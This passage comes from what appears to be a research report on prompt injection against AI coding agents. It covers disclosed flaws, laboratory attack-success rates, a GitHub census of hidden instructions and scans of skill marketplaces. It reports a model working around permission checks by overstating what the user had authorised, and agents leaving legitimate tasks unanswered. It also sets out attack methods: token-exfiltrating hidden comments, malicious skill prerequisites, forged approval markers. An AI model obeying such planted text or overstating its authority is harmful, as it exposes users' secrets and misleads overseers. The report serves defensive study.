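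The makers have a good case when the commands come from a project that the developer has agreed to trust. Someone who trusts a project usually installs and runs it, and an attacker's code could already be in the install scripts, the tests or the program itself, so a malicious hook adds little risk. Asking separately about every hook and server would also slow down honest teams, and many people would probably approve the requests without reading them. A single request for consent also makes responsibility clear, because the maker has to fix any bug that lets code run before the user consents, and the user is responsible for the choice to trust the project.

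Anthropic's repairs to Claude Code fit this rule. Anthropic changed what the program does to fix the two flaws that took effect before consent, but it addressed the hook flaw, which needed a click, with a better warning. The better warning also lends some support to the critics, since consent means little if the dialog does not explain what will happen.

The argument is weaker for developers who want to inspect a project before deciding whether to run it. If an agent will not start in an untrusted folder, they have to declare the folder trusted before the agent can help them inspect it. That trust also goes out of date, because developers grant it once but each update from colleagues or strangers can bring in new settings.

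In indirect prompt injection, the planted text may come from outside the folder, such as from a web page or an issue that a stranger wrote. A developer who trusts their own company's project has not agreed to let that stranger change its settings. If a tool's maker counts the resulting change as permitted by the user, it is extending the user's consent to someone they were not asked about.

The dispute matters to companies because behaviour that a maker considers intended may never get a CVE number or a patch, so software that looks for known vulnerabilities will not report it. A company would have to restrict the behaviour through its own settings or decide which projects employees may open.

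### From a demonstration to a company's actual exposure

A good disclosure is strong evidence that an attack was possible, but only on a particular version and under the conditions of the test. When a researcher's code opens the calculator app before the user has answered the trust dialog, the flaw is hard to dispute, and a patch from the tool's maker is further confirmation.

CVE numbers are a poor guide to how many such flaws exist. Black Hat's *BadVibes* (2026), a conference presentation, lists 26 command-injection flaws that researchers reported in 16 coding tools. In one Gemini CLI flaw, the safety check recognised a harmless command but missed code beside it that the shell would also run. Only seven of the 26 flaws had CVE numbers, and five of those numbers were reserved but not yet public. The two public numbers were both for Claude Code, which had four reported flaws. Kiro also had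 four, but none had a CVE number. A buyer who compared products by their CVE counts would have ranked Claude Code worst, partly because its flaws were on the public record. The full list also depends on where researchers chose to look.

Disclosures also do not show how often attackers use a flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) includes an April 2026 assessment of the Codex flaw by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It lists exploitation as "poc", or proof of concept, which means a demonstration existed but no attack was known. ITPro likewise reports no evidence that anyone had exploited GhostApproval. Attacks may still have gone unnoticed, because a victim might never connect a stolen key with a project they opened weeks before. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) rates the severity of the Codex flaw 9.8 out of 10, but that score describes how easy and damaging an attack would be,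 not how many have happened.

Whether a laptop is exposed depends on which version of the tool it runs, and records can disagree about which versions are affected. Mill and Vanunu state that Codex 0.23.0 contains the fix and that they tested it. The CVE entry, published almost eight months after the fix, lists 0.23.0 as affected. This disagreement no longer matters for laptops that have since moved to 0.146.0, the version with the Plugin4Shell fix.

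Updates close known flaws, but new ones in the same classes keep appearing. In June 2026, months after the fixes to Claude Code and Codex CLI, *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber) described attacks on Cursor CLI, Kiro, the Codex desktop app and Gemini CLI that could begin when someone simply opened a project. In late September, Digital Matters found no CVE number or maker's advisory for Plugin4Shell, so a security team that waited for either would not have known that Claude Code needed an update.

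## How often planted instructions succeed in controlled experiments

A disclosed flaw shows that an attack worked on one version of a tool. To measure how often attacks work, researchers plant malicious instructions in projects, run an agent on those projects many times, and count the successful attacks.

### How the experiments work

The researchers copy a real project into a container, which is a disposable, isolated environment, and plant an attack in one of the project's files. They also set up a harmless file to represent a developer's secrets and a fake server to represent the attacker's. They then give the agent an ordinary request, such as running the tests, and let it work without interruption. The attack succeeds if the contents of the harmless file reach the fake server. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attack succeeds.

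Some experiments also report an alert rate, the share of runs in which the agent warned the user about the planted content or refused it. The alert rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. A run counts towards both if the agent sends off the secret and then warns the user, and towards neither if the agent misses the attack but happens not to run the poisoned file.

All of these rates apply to cases where the developer has already opened a poisoned project. The share of developers who would lose their keys also depends on how often developers open such projects, which the experiments do not measure.

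### An early result from 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large tests, which covered Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers hid instructions in rule files of the kind that developers download from public collections. They took 314 test cases from an open-source library that security staff use to check their detection software. They described each command in neutral language, removing words such as "adversary" and "steal", and told the agent to run it as a "MANDATORY FIRST STEP". Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

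The 84% figure counts every attack in which the agent ran the planted command, so it measures obedience more than damage. Some commands were mild, such as one that lists the environment variables, but others were more serious. Liu and colleagues describe an assistant that searched for cloud credentials on an attacker's behalf. It started with the whole disk, then switched to the home folder because the full search was inefficient. A fixed malicious script could have made that change only if its author had foreseen the problem.

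The team had set commands to run automatically, so no one could refuse them. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

### The same attack under different requests

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the danger depends on the developer's request. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), keeps the attack nearly constant and varies what the developer asks for, how they word it, and which skills or rules the agent has loaded.

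The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 popular GitHub projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The team tested 48 combinations of four tasks, four prompt styles and three skill or rule settings. They ran each combination on every project once with each of two ways of hiding the attack, for 1,920 runs in total.

The attack was a single command that read the container's list of user accounts and sent it to the fake server. In half of the runs, the command appeared directly in a setup or test file. In the other half, that file called a script hidden in a folder whose name suggested routine build tools.

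The team planted code, whereas Liu and colleagues had planted sentences addressed to the model. CIPR mostly measures whether an agent notices malicious code before running it, although its designers call it a prompt-injection benchmark.

| Task | Attack success | Alert rate | Task completed | Completed with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
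| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

Each row covers about 480 runs, which gives the attack success rates a margin of error of three to five percentage points. Running the tests was about 5.3 times as risky as fixing a bug. (The paper's abstract puts the gap at 4.5 times, which does not match its own figures.)

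These rates apply to an agent with permission to do anything. Codex's default network block would have stopped the upload or made it wait for the user's approval. Zhu and colleagues did not test any setting that required approval.

### Why running the tests is the riskiest request

Running a project's tests requires an agent to execute files that it might otherwise only inspect. Zhu and colleagues argue that the task also changes how the agent interprets what it reads. They compare two runs on Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. When Codex was asked to install the project, it examined the setup file, noticed a suspicious command and warned the user before running anything. When it was asked to run the tests, it read the poisoned test file, treated it as part of the test infrastructure, and repeatedly fixed errors and reran the tests without mentioning the command.

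The totals are consistent with this explanation. In runs without skills or rules where Codex had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 26.4% for installation. The alert rates were 11.3% and 35.7%, respectively. So Codex had usually seen the malicious command but did not object to it.

But the experiment varied both the task and the file containing the command. The command was in a setup file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three. An upload may look more out of place in a setup file than among tests for a library that sends web requests. Separating the two effects would require planting the command in the same file for all four tasks.

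The comparison between running tests and fixing bugs doesn't have this problem, because the command was in a test file both times. The attack succeeded less often when Codex was fixing bugs, mainly because Codex usually didn't run the poisoned file. It raised an alert in only 1.3% of the bug-fixing runs, and a developer who ran the full test suite afterwards could still have set off the attack.

An agent can also run a file without reading it. The paper's percentages imply that Codex never opened the poisoned setup file in 22 of the installation runs without skills or rules, and that the attack succeeded in 11 of those. A defence that checks only what the model reads would miss these cases.

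### Whether the wording of a request matters

Zhu and colleagues collected 1,296 prompts from social media screenshots to find realistic prompt styles, then sorted the 635 they kept into 15 styles. They used the three styles that had differed most from a neutral request in a preliminary trial. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with neutral wording, 26.5% with prompts full of typos, 21.1% with chatty, vague prompts, and 20.5% with terse prompts that left out most of the detail.

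The evidence that the styles really differ is weak. A test across all four gave a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the terse style with the neutral one gave a p-value of 0.036, which would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The styles were also chosen because they stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them.

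The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the drop with terse prompts. In the main results, it suggests that an agent with an underspecified request explores the project more thoroughly and so discovers the poisoned file. In a later case study, it argues that the agent does less. On a keyboard-firmware project, the neutral request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, which reached the poisoned tests. The terse request led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, and the agent stopped before reaching the poisoned tests.

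Most of the figures support the second explanation. With terse prompts, Codex read the poisoned file about as often as with neutral ones, raised slightly fewer alerts and completed fewer tasks (54.7% against 62.3%). More thorough exploration should have increased at least the file reads and alerts. The firmware example is a weak illustration because it comes from an issue-fixing task, and terse prompts did not lower attack success on those tasks overall. The whole drop came from tasks that involved installing projects and running tests. Leaving out detail would also be a poor defence if it works by making the agent do less of the job.

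### Security rules written into the prompt

A company can easily add a few lines to its rule files telling agents to be careful. In CIPR, one third of the runs used ordinary skills from GitHub, and another third used such skills plus security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code or a requirement to ask before making network requests. The remaining runs had neither.

With the security rules, the alert rate rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. Attack success fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 22.6% with no skills or rules.

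Zhu and colleagues attribute this to timing, because the agent often warned the user while the planted command was running or after it had finished. A rule in a prompt can make the model more likely to comment on an upload, but it cannot stop a command that the harness has already started. They recommend that the harness stop all execution when the agent raises an alert. That would help only when the alert comes before the upload, so they also suggest checking setup and test files before anything runs.

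The overall figure may hide a benefit for installation, where attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with skills alone and 18.8% with skills and security rules. Codex was most inclined to inspect files first in this task, so a reminder might help there. For bug fixing, the rate rose slightly, from 9.6% to 11.9%. Each figure is based on about 160 runs, too few to tell whether the rules helped with one task and not another.

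The rules do not seem to have made the agent less useful. Codex completed 57.2% of tasks with skills and rules and 55.8% with skills alone. It completed 64.3% with neither, so the borrowed skills may have hurt its performance.

Alert rates are also harder to measure than uploads. CIPR used the language model GPT-4o to decide whether each transcript contained a warning. On a sample of 192 transcripts, human reviewers found the same alert rate as GPT-4o, 10.4%, but GPT-4o had wrongly flagged three transcripts and missed three others. The average rates are probably accurate, though individual labels could be wrong.

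### The same test on other agents

Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs without skills or rules on other combinations of agent and model, including OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

| Agent and model | Attack success, all tasks | Attack success, running tests | Alert rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 41.9% | 12.8% |
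| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 8.5% |

In Codex, GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5 were almost equally vulnerable to planted instructions. Changing the harness had a much larger effect, with GPT-5.4 about a third as vulnerable in OpenCode as in Codex. Its alert rate was also lower in OpenCode, so it was not detecting more attacks there.

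These runs are no basis for choosing Claude Code over Codex. Claude Code looks safest in them, but the paper also reports that it completed none of its 610 tasks. An agent that fails to install a project or run its tests may never reach the planted command. The zero completion rate could instead be a scoring error, since the paper gives two different completion rates for the same Codex runs, 64.3% and 36.8%. In a smaller set of runs with ordinary skills, Claude Code completed 15.7% of its tasks, and 9.0% of the attacks succeeded.

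### Zero successes in a browser, forty out of forty with a skill

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in two settings. In the first, the models worked as browser agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing. Saban wrote the attacks by hand and placed them on mock websites, including a bank and a staff portal, as pop-ups, hidden text and fake policy notices. None of the attacks succeeded in 140 runs of multi-step tasks.

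Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attack has the same probability p of working and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no success in 140 runs is then (1 − p)¹⁴⁰. If p were 1%, this would be about 24%, so a run of 140 failures would be unremarkable. The upper bound is the value of p at which it would become very surprising. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so:

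(1 − p)¹⁴⁰ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/140) ≈ 0.026

The data are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. This bound applies only to attacks like those tested, and the runs were not really independent because they reused a small number of tasks and templates.

The result also depends on Saban's decision to drop a banking task after the balance shown on the page stopped matching the expected answer. That task had produced the only two successful attacks, in which a banner said the job was already complete and the agent stopped. The wrong balance made it impossible to score the task properly, but had no obvious bearing on whether the agent obeyed the banner. With the banking runs included, the result is two in 158, and the upper bound rises to 4.5%.

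In the second setting, the same models worked as coding agents and loaded malicious skills. The most effective skill against Sonnet 4.6 was an eight-step checklist for releasing software, whose first step ran a long script that supposedly checked the environment. It succeeded in all 40 attempts. The most effective skill against GPT-5.4 contained an instruction to add a "backup" location, which belonged to the attacker, and send the company's code there. It worked in 79 of 100 runs.

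The "up to 100%" in the paper's summary describes one skill. Sonnet 4.6's average over three skills was 33.3%, or 40 successes in 120 runs, so the other two never worked. One of them was the backup trick that did so well against GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's average over six skills was 66.8%. An attacker who knew which model a company used could choose a skill that works against that model.

Saban concludes that safety training is specific to the setting, and that developers have concentrated on browsers because researchers have attacked them so heavily. That is plausible, but the two tests also differed in whether the model was supposed to follow the text. The user chooses to load a skill and the model is meant to follow it, which isn't true of a pop-up on a web page. Saban answers that in both cases the user is honest and the author of the text is hostile, which is true but doesn't settle how much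 weight the model should give the text.

The scoring differed as well. The browser test checked for particular actions by the agent, such as typing a planted ID number. The coding test used a scripted imitation of a terminal, and a language model judged from the transcript whether the harm had occurred.

Results for another Claude model show the opposite pattern to Saban's comparison. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Saban's comparison therefore doesn't establish that browsing is safe and coding is dangerous, because a model's resistance in one setting is a poor predictor of its resistance in the other.

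### Training models to resist

Developers also try to train the model to ignore planted instructions. They show it examples of such attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task. If this works, it protects people who have never heard of prompt injection, and the company doesn't have to configure anything.

Saban found evidence that the resistance in the browser test came from training rather than careful prompting. The attacks failed even when the system prompt told Sonnet 4.6 to "Follow any instructions or notices you see on the page". In Anthropic's own browser test, which Saban cites, attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

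The best published result is for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its safety tests. If the scenarios were independent, the same calculation as before would give an upper bound of 2.8% on the success rate. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

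Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that in coding, attacks adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, finds that robustness to indirect prompt injection improved again. Anthropic announced the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

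These are a developer's accounts of its own products, though Gray Swan's benchmark is external. They also concern planted instructions more than planted code. A model that has learned to ignore a sentence in a README might still run a poisoned test file, because the user asked it to run the tests. A model that resists outsiders' instructions may also still misbehave without them. The same review of the September card describes Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks to finish a task, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised.

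### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed attack uses the same text on every model, while an adaptive attacker observes what fails and tries something else. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat and good for comparing products, but they become less informative once developers train models on them or on similar text. A low success rate may then show only that the model resists attacks similar to those in its training.

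Saban thinks this explains much of the gap between the browser result and earlier research, in which attackers succeeded 42% to 98% of the time. Some of those attackers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a second model for finding text that works, and the resulting text can look very different from what a person would write. Saban's attacks imitated published techniques in ordinary prose. But the earlier studies mostly tested older models, so better training could also explain part of the gap.

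Saban ran a simple automated attacker that added random strings to the handwritten attacks and kept whichever version did best. It failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack, and the whole test cost about $10. Saban describes it as the cheapest attacker of this kind and expects stronger ones to do better. *Trojan Horse* (2026) found that, against commercial coding agents, attacks refined over repeated trials did far better than attacks placed at random.

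Repeated attempts help the attacker even without refinement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of that model, the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred would be about 99%. The actual rate is lower, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 17.8% to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and it still reached 57.1% with safeguards.

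A low success rate means little without the number of attempts. The 0.41% for Fable 5 comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. It is an excellent result if it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. If it is instead the share of single attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent tries would get through in about 56% of scenarios.

Anyone can buy a coding agent, so an attacker can test planted instructions privately until some work, then publish only the working version in a public project that many developers may open. For a company, the figures for adaptive attacks are therefore probably the better guide to the risk from a determined attacker. The figures for fixed attacks are probably more useful for judging the risk from careless or outdated attacks.

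### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The 84%, 45.5%, 2.0% and 0% figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a record of progress. *Your AI, My Shell* counted commands that the agent ran, CIPR counted secrets that reached a server, and the Gray Swan figure for Opus 5 allows the attacker 15 attempts. One experiment planted a rule file, and another planted working code.

Attack success rates can be hard to compare even when they come from the same developer. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 in its coding test, and 2.09% of the time against the later Opus 4.8 in the test reported with Fable 5. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker. Some studies report no success rate. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared seven tools that connect to MCP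 servers and rated Claude Code's risk "low to medium" and Cursor's "medium to high", based partly on their history of reported flaws. These ratings cannot be converted into attack success rates.

Comparisons are most reliable within one experiment, where the attack, the permissions and the scoring stay the same, so CIPR's gap between running tests and fixing bugs is more informative than its 45.5% figure alone.

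Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. In June 2026, Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6, which both CIPR and Saban tested, and Anthropic reports that the new model resists prompt injection better. OpenAI has released successors to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Zhu and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could repeat CIPR on current models to find out whether running the tests is still the weak point.

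Researchers often cannot repeat older experiments. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target of two well-known attack studies, but Anthropic withdrew the model before the paper was finished. Of the six attack studies Saban reviewed, four had used models that were no longer available and had never released the text of their most successful attacks.

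## Planted instructions found in public repositories and skill marketplaces

Researchers have to search public sites to learn how often attackers plant instructions outside the laboratory. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), published in November, was the first large census of such instructions on GitHub. Other teams have scanned skill marketplaces, where the share of malicious items is thousands of times higher than on GitHub.

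### How the GitHub census worked

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project, propose a change to its code (a pull request) or post a comment. Many projects now have agents that read this text to label new issues, review changes or run commands in the release pipeline, often with a credential that can alter the project. Most agents receive the raw text, including HTML comments, which browsers don't display. A maintainer (one of the people who run the project) may therefore see a harmless bug report while their agent also reads hidden instructions.

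In July 2026, someone filed a plausible bug report on Google's Gemini CLI and hid a comment in it for the project's agent that finds duplicate issues. The comment contained instructions to copy the project's access token into a variable with an innocent name and to encode the token, which prevents GitHub from automatically masking it in logs. Any later step that printed the variable would have leaked the token.

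Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests opened on GitHub from June to September 2026. They added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that includes comments, which let them go back to August 2025. They also fetched the README files of the two million projects with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

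The researchers searched for concealment, whatever the wording, because a simpler keyword search worked badly. When they tried 3,721 suspicious phrases on one month of data, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

| Stage | Issues, pull requests and comments left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, after a filter for routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
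| Flagged by a fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removal of template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by a person as addressed to AI | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

The researchers told the fast model to flag anything doubtful, and the stronger model re-examined each flagged item with the project's name as context. The template step was needed because GitHub copies a project's issue template, including any hidden notes, into each new issue. Without that step, the researchers would have mistaken the projects' own text in 7,890 authors' posts for something those authors wrote.

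People then reviewed every remaining item, along with its project and sometimes the project's code. The models had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but only 32 were. The reviewers found another 11 attacks among items the models had put in a different category. Relying on the models' labels alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold. However, the review could not recover any attacks that the models had already discarded.

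### What the 43 attacks tried to do

Nakibly and Babo counted hidden text as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. They found 43 attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen were meant to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for an unrelated job, and eight to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling it to mark an issue as already checked. Nine of the 43 named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the project's configuration first.

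The count includes some mild cases. One account filed the same bait issue in 11 of its own projects, asking any agent that worked on it to star and follow the account's other work. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo counted these because such services can also receive real secrets.

A search of README files found four more attacks, consisting of two texts that each appeared in a project and its renamed copy. One text told language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other told coding agents to download, launch and train a model without asking the user for confirmation, which is reckless but not obviously malicious. A further search of 250,000 README files from new projects found no attacks.

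On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so agents can still read it.

### How harmless hidden text creates an opening

Most of the hidden text was benign. In 374 cases it was used to steer what an AI tool wrote, for example by asking GitHub Copilot to review in Japanese. In 345 it was used to restrict agents or ask them to identify themselves. The other 1,519 findings, two thirds of the total, came from projects coordinating their own agents. This use grew fivefold between June and September relative to the number of new issues and pull requests.

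In a project called aidevops, several agents share a list of issues. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden comment with its name, the time and a random number, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. The agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. This is a simple way to stop two agents from doing the same work, but the claim is plain text in a public thread. An outsider could also post a claim, and the agents would skip that issue unless they checked who wrote it.

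A forged approval would do more damage, because outsiders could approve their own changes if a program acted on it without checking who wrote it. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the programs check who wrote a marker, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest was a fake note to the agent that sorts issues for a Microsoft project, written in a format the attacker had invented. They recommend that projects accept markers only from trusted accounts and, for anything that grants permission, use labels or status checks that only maintainers can set.

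### Replaying the attacks and removing hidden comments

Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five models, using a short prompt for the kind of agent each attacker had targeted. The small, fast GPT-5.6 Luna carried out eight of them (19%), one only in part. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models carried out none. Luna's result matters because projects have good reason to pick a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

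Agents that resisted the hidden text sometimes left the legitimate task undone too. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 returned none in 16. The hidden text did not cause some of these refusals, since Opus still refused six items without it.

The replay used simulated tools that recorded each request without running it. Each model responded only once per attack, so attacks that needed several steps were judged on the first step alone. The short prompts only approximated the projects' real set-ups, which may have more or fewer defences. Even if the attacks were independent, no successes in 43 runs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 8%, by the same calculation as for the browser experiment.

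When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model carried out any attack, but the design of the test almost guaranteed this. All 43 attacks were in HTML comments, the only kind of hidden text the researchers had looked for in issues, and they scored a model as compliant only if it took the action with the comments present and not with them removed. The result confirms that the filter deletes this kind of attack, but the test did not cover instructions in visible text.

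Removing hidden text is still a useful defence because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. GitHub already does this for its Copilot cloud agent. But it also deletes a project's own markers and instructions, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only hidden text from outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots wrote. That rule would have let through 13 of the 43 attacks because they came from the project owner's account. Eleven of those were the bait issues, where the owner was the threat to the visiting agent.

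### What the census misses

The census leaves out visible instructions, private projects, commit messages, code and rule files. It also has limited coverage of comments, because by August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2% of the issue volume in the researchers' own collection. Liu and colleagues poisoned rule files, which the census excludes, in their laboratory tests, so multiplying their success rates by the census figure would not give a developer's risk.

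*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports planted instructions on thousands of web pages, most of them generated from a small set of templates. Nakibly and Babo estimate the rate at roughly 13 per million web pages, compared with 16 per million GitHub items. Both figures include harmless and defensive text, so neither is a rate of attacks.

### What scans of skill marketplaces found

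Attackers can plant instructions in a skill they publish themselves, without having to slip text into someone else's project. In February 2026, Snyk (2026) announced ToxicSkills, a study of 3,984 skills. It covered every skill on ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, and the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh.

Snyk's team scanned skills with a tool that combined fixed rules with language models, then reviewed flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76, or 1.9% of all those scanned, were malicious (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). The team did not have time to review every flagged skill, so there may have been more. In a typical attack, the skill has a "Prerequisites" section with instructions for the agent to download a helper program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot open.

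Snyk's more widely quoted figures count scanner warnings. The scanner gave at least one "critical" warning to 13.4% of skills and a warning of some kind to 36.8%, or 1,467 skills. Some of those warnings could mean only that the skill reads web pages. The headline of Snyk's announcement nevertheless described all 1,467 skills as "malicious payloads" and reported prompt injection in 36%. In the technical report, the scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. Snyk both scanned the skills and checked the results.

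Academic teams have since scanned far more skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake credentials. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that had behaved suspiciously. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) used a small model to find the passages most likely to steer an agent and a larger one to assess them. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of seven marketplaces for dangerous operations spread across a skill's instructions and code. In all three studies, people made the final decision about whether a skill was malicious.

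| Study | Skills scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | about 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |

Researchers can disagree about whether a confirmed case is malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, re-examined the 157 skills from the second row and required evidence that the skill's author meant to harm the user. Only 95 met that standard, and 34 were benign. Liu, Chen and colleagues had taken the marketplaces' removal of all 157 as support for their labels, but an operator might simply remove whatever a security team reports.

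Automatic warnings are a much poorer guide. One scanner on ClawHub advises against installing 45.8% of skills, according to Yang and colleagues. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33. A language model then compared 2,887 flagged cases with the surrounding project, and 15 still looked suspicious. That check excluded ClawHub and could miss a malicious skill if the attacker had built a convincing project around it. Legitimate security tools can trigger false alarms because they have to contain dangerous-looking commands. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports that such tools made up most of the highest-scoring skills in its scan.

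Scanners also miss attacks. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three marketplaces that already ran security checks. ClawHub added screening after the February reports, but Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills there that the screening had not blocked.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The lowest rate in these scans is about one malicious skill in 1,000, compared with one malicious GitHub item in 3.3 million. Much of the gap comes from the different denominators. People publish skills for agents to follow, whereas most GitHub issues and comments are conversations between people, and many will never reach an agent with useful access.

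A hidden comment in a repository issue reaches the agents that read that issue, while a single skill can reach anyone who searches the marketplace. Attackers can also copy skills with little effort. One account published more than 40 of the malicious skills that Snyk found, and a single actor made 54.1% of the 157 in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but Yang and colleagues had 193 left after removing duplicates and confirmed 148.

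The definitions also differ, since a skill counts as malicious if it contains ordinary malware in a script, while the census counted only hidden text addressed to an AI. Rates vary by marketplace too, and in the *MalSkills* scan about 0.6% of skills on ClawHub were malicious, compared with about 0.02% on skills.sh. ClawHub mainly serves OpenClaw users, so its rate may be a poor estimate for people who install skills for a coding agent at work.

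### Whether rare attacks mean low risk

The attacks were spread unevenly across GitHub. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Gemini CLI received four. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of those four attacks was number 28,901, so roughly one in 7,200 entries up to that point was an attack. That is several hundred times the average rate across GitHub. An attacker who stole a credential from such a project could also tamper with software that many other people install.

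If a company's projects are private, strangers cannot open issues there. Its employees' agents may still read public issues and READMEs, but the census suggests that hidden attacks on passing readers are very rare. Skills are probably the larger risk. Snyk found that developers who had any skills had 18 on average. If 100 such developers chose theirs at random from marketplaces where 0.10% to 0.27% of skills were malicious, they would install about two to five malicious skills in total. Developers do not choose at random, however, and Snyk's scanner gave no critical warnings to the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. But popularity is weak protection, because Snyk also found malicious skills with high download counts and warns that attackers can inflate those counts.

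Neither kind of search measures how many attacks succeeded. Nakibly and Babo could see what attackers had posted but not what the projects' agents did with it. A confirmed malicious skill counts the same however many people installed it.

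## Reported incidents at companies

Incident reports describe harm that a company has noticed and chosen to disclose, unlike scans of public sites, which count the attacks that people post. The best reports come from the affected organisations, which have the logs and can often reconstruct how an attacker got in. These reports also help show how much an AI tool contributed. In most of the thefts reported in 2026, it contributed very little.

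### Malicious packages that planted an MCP server

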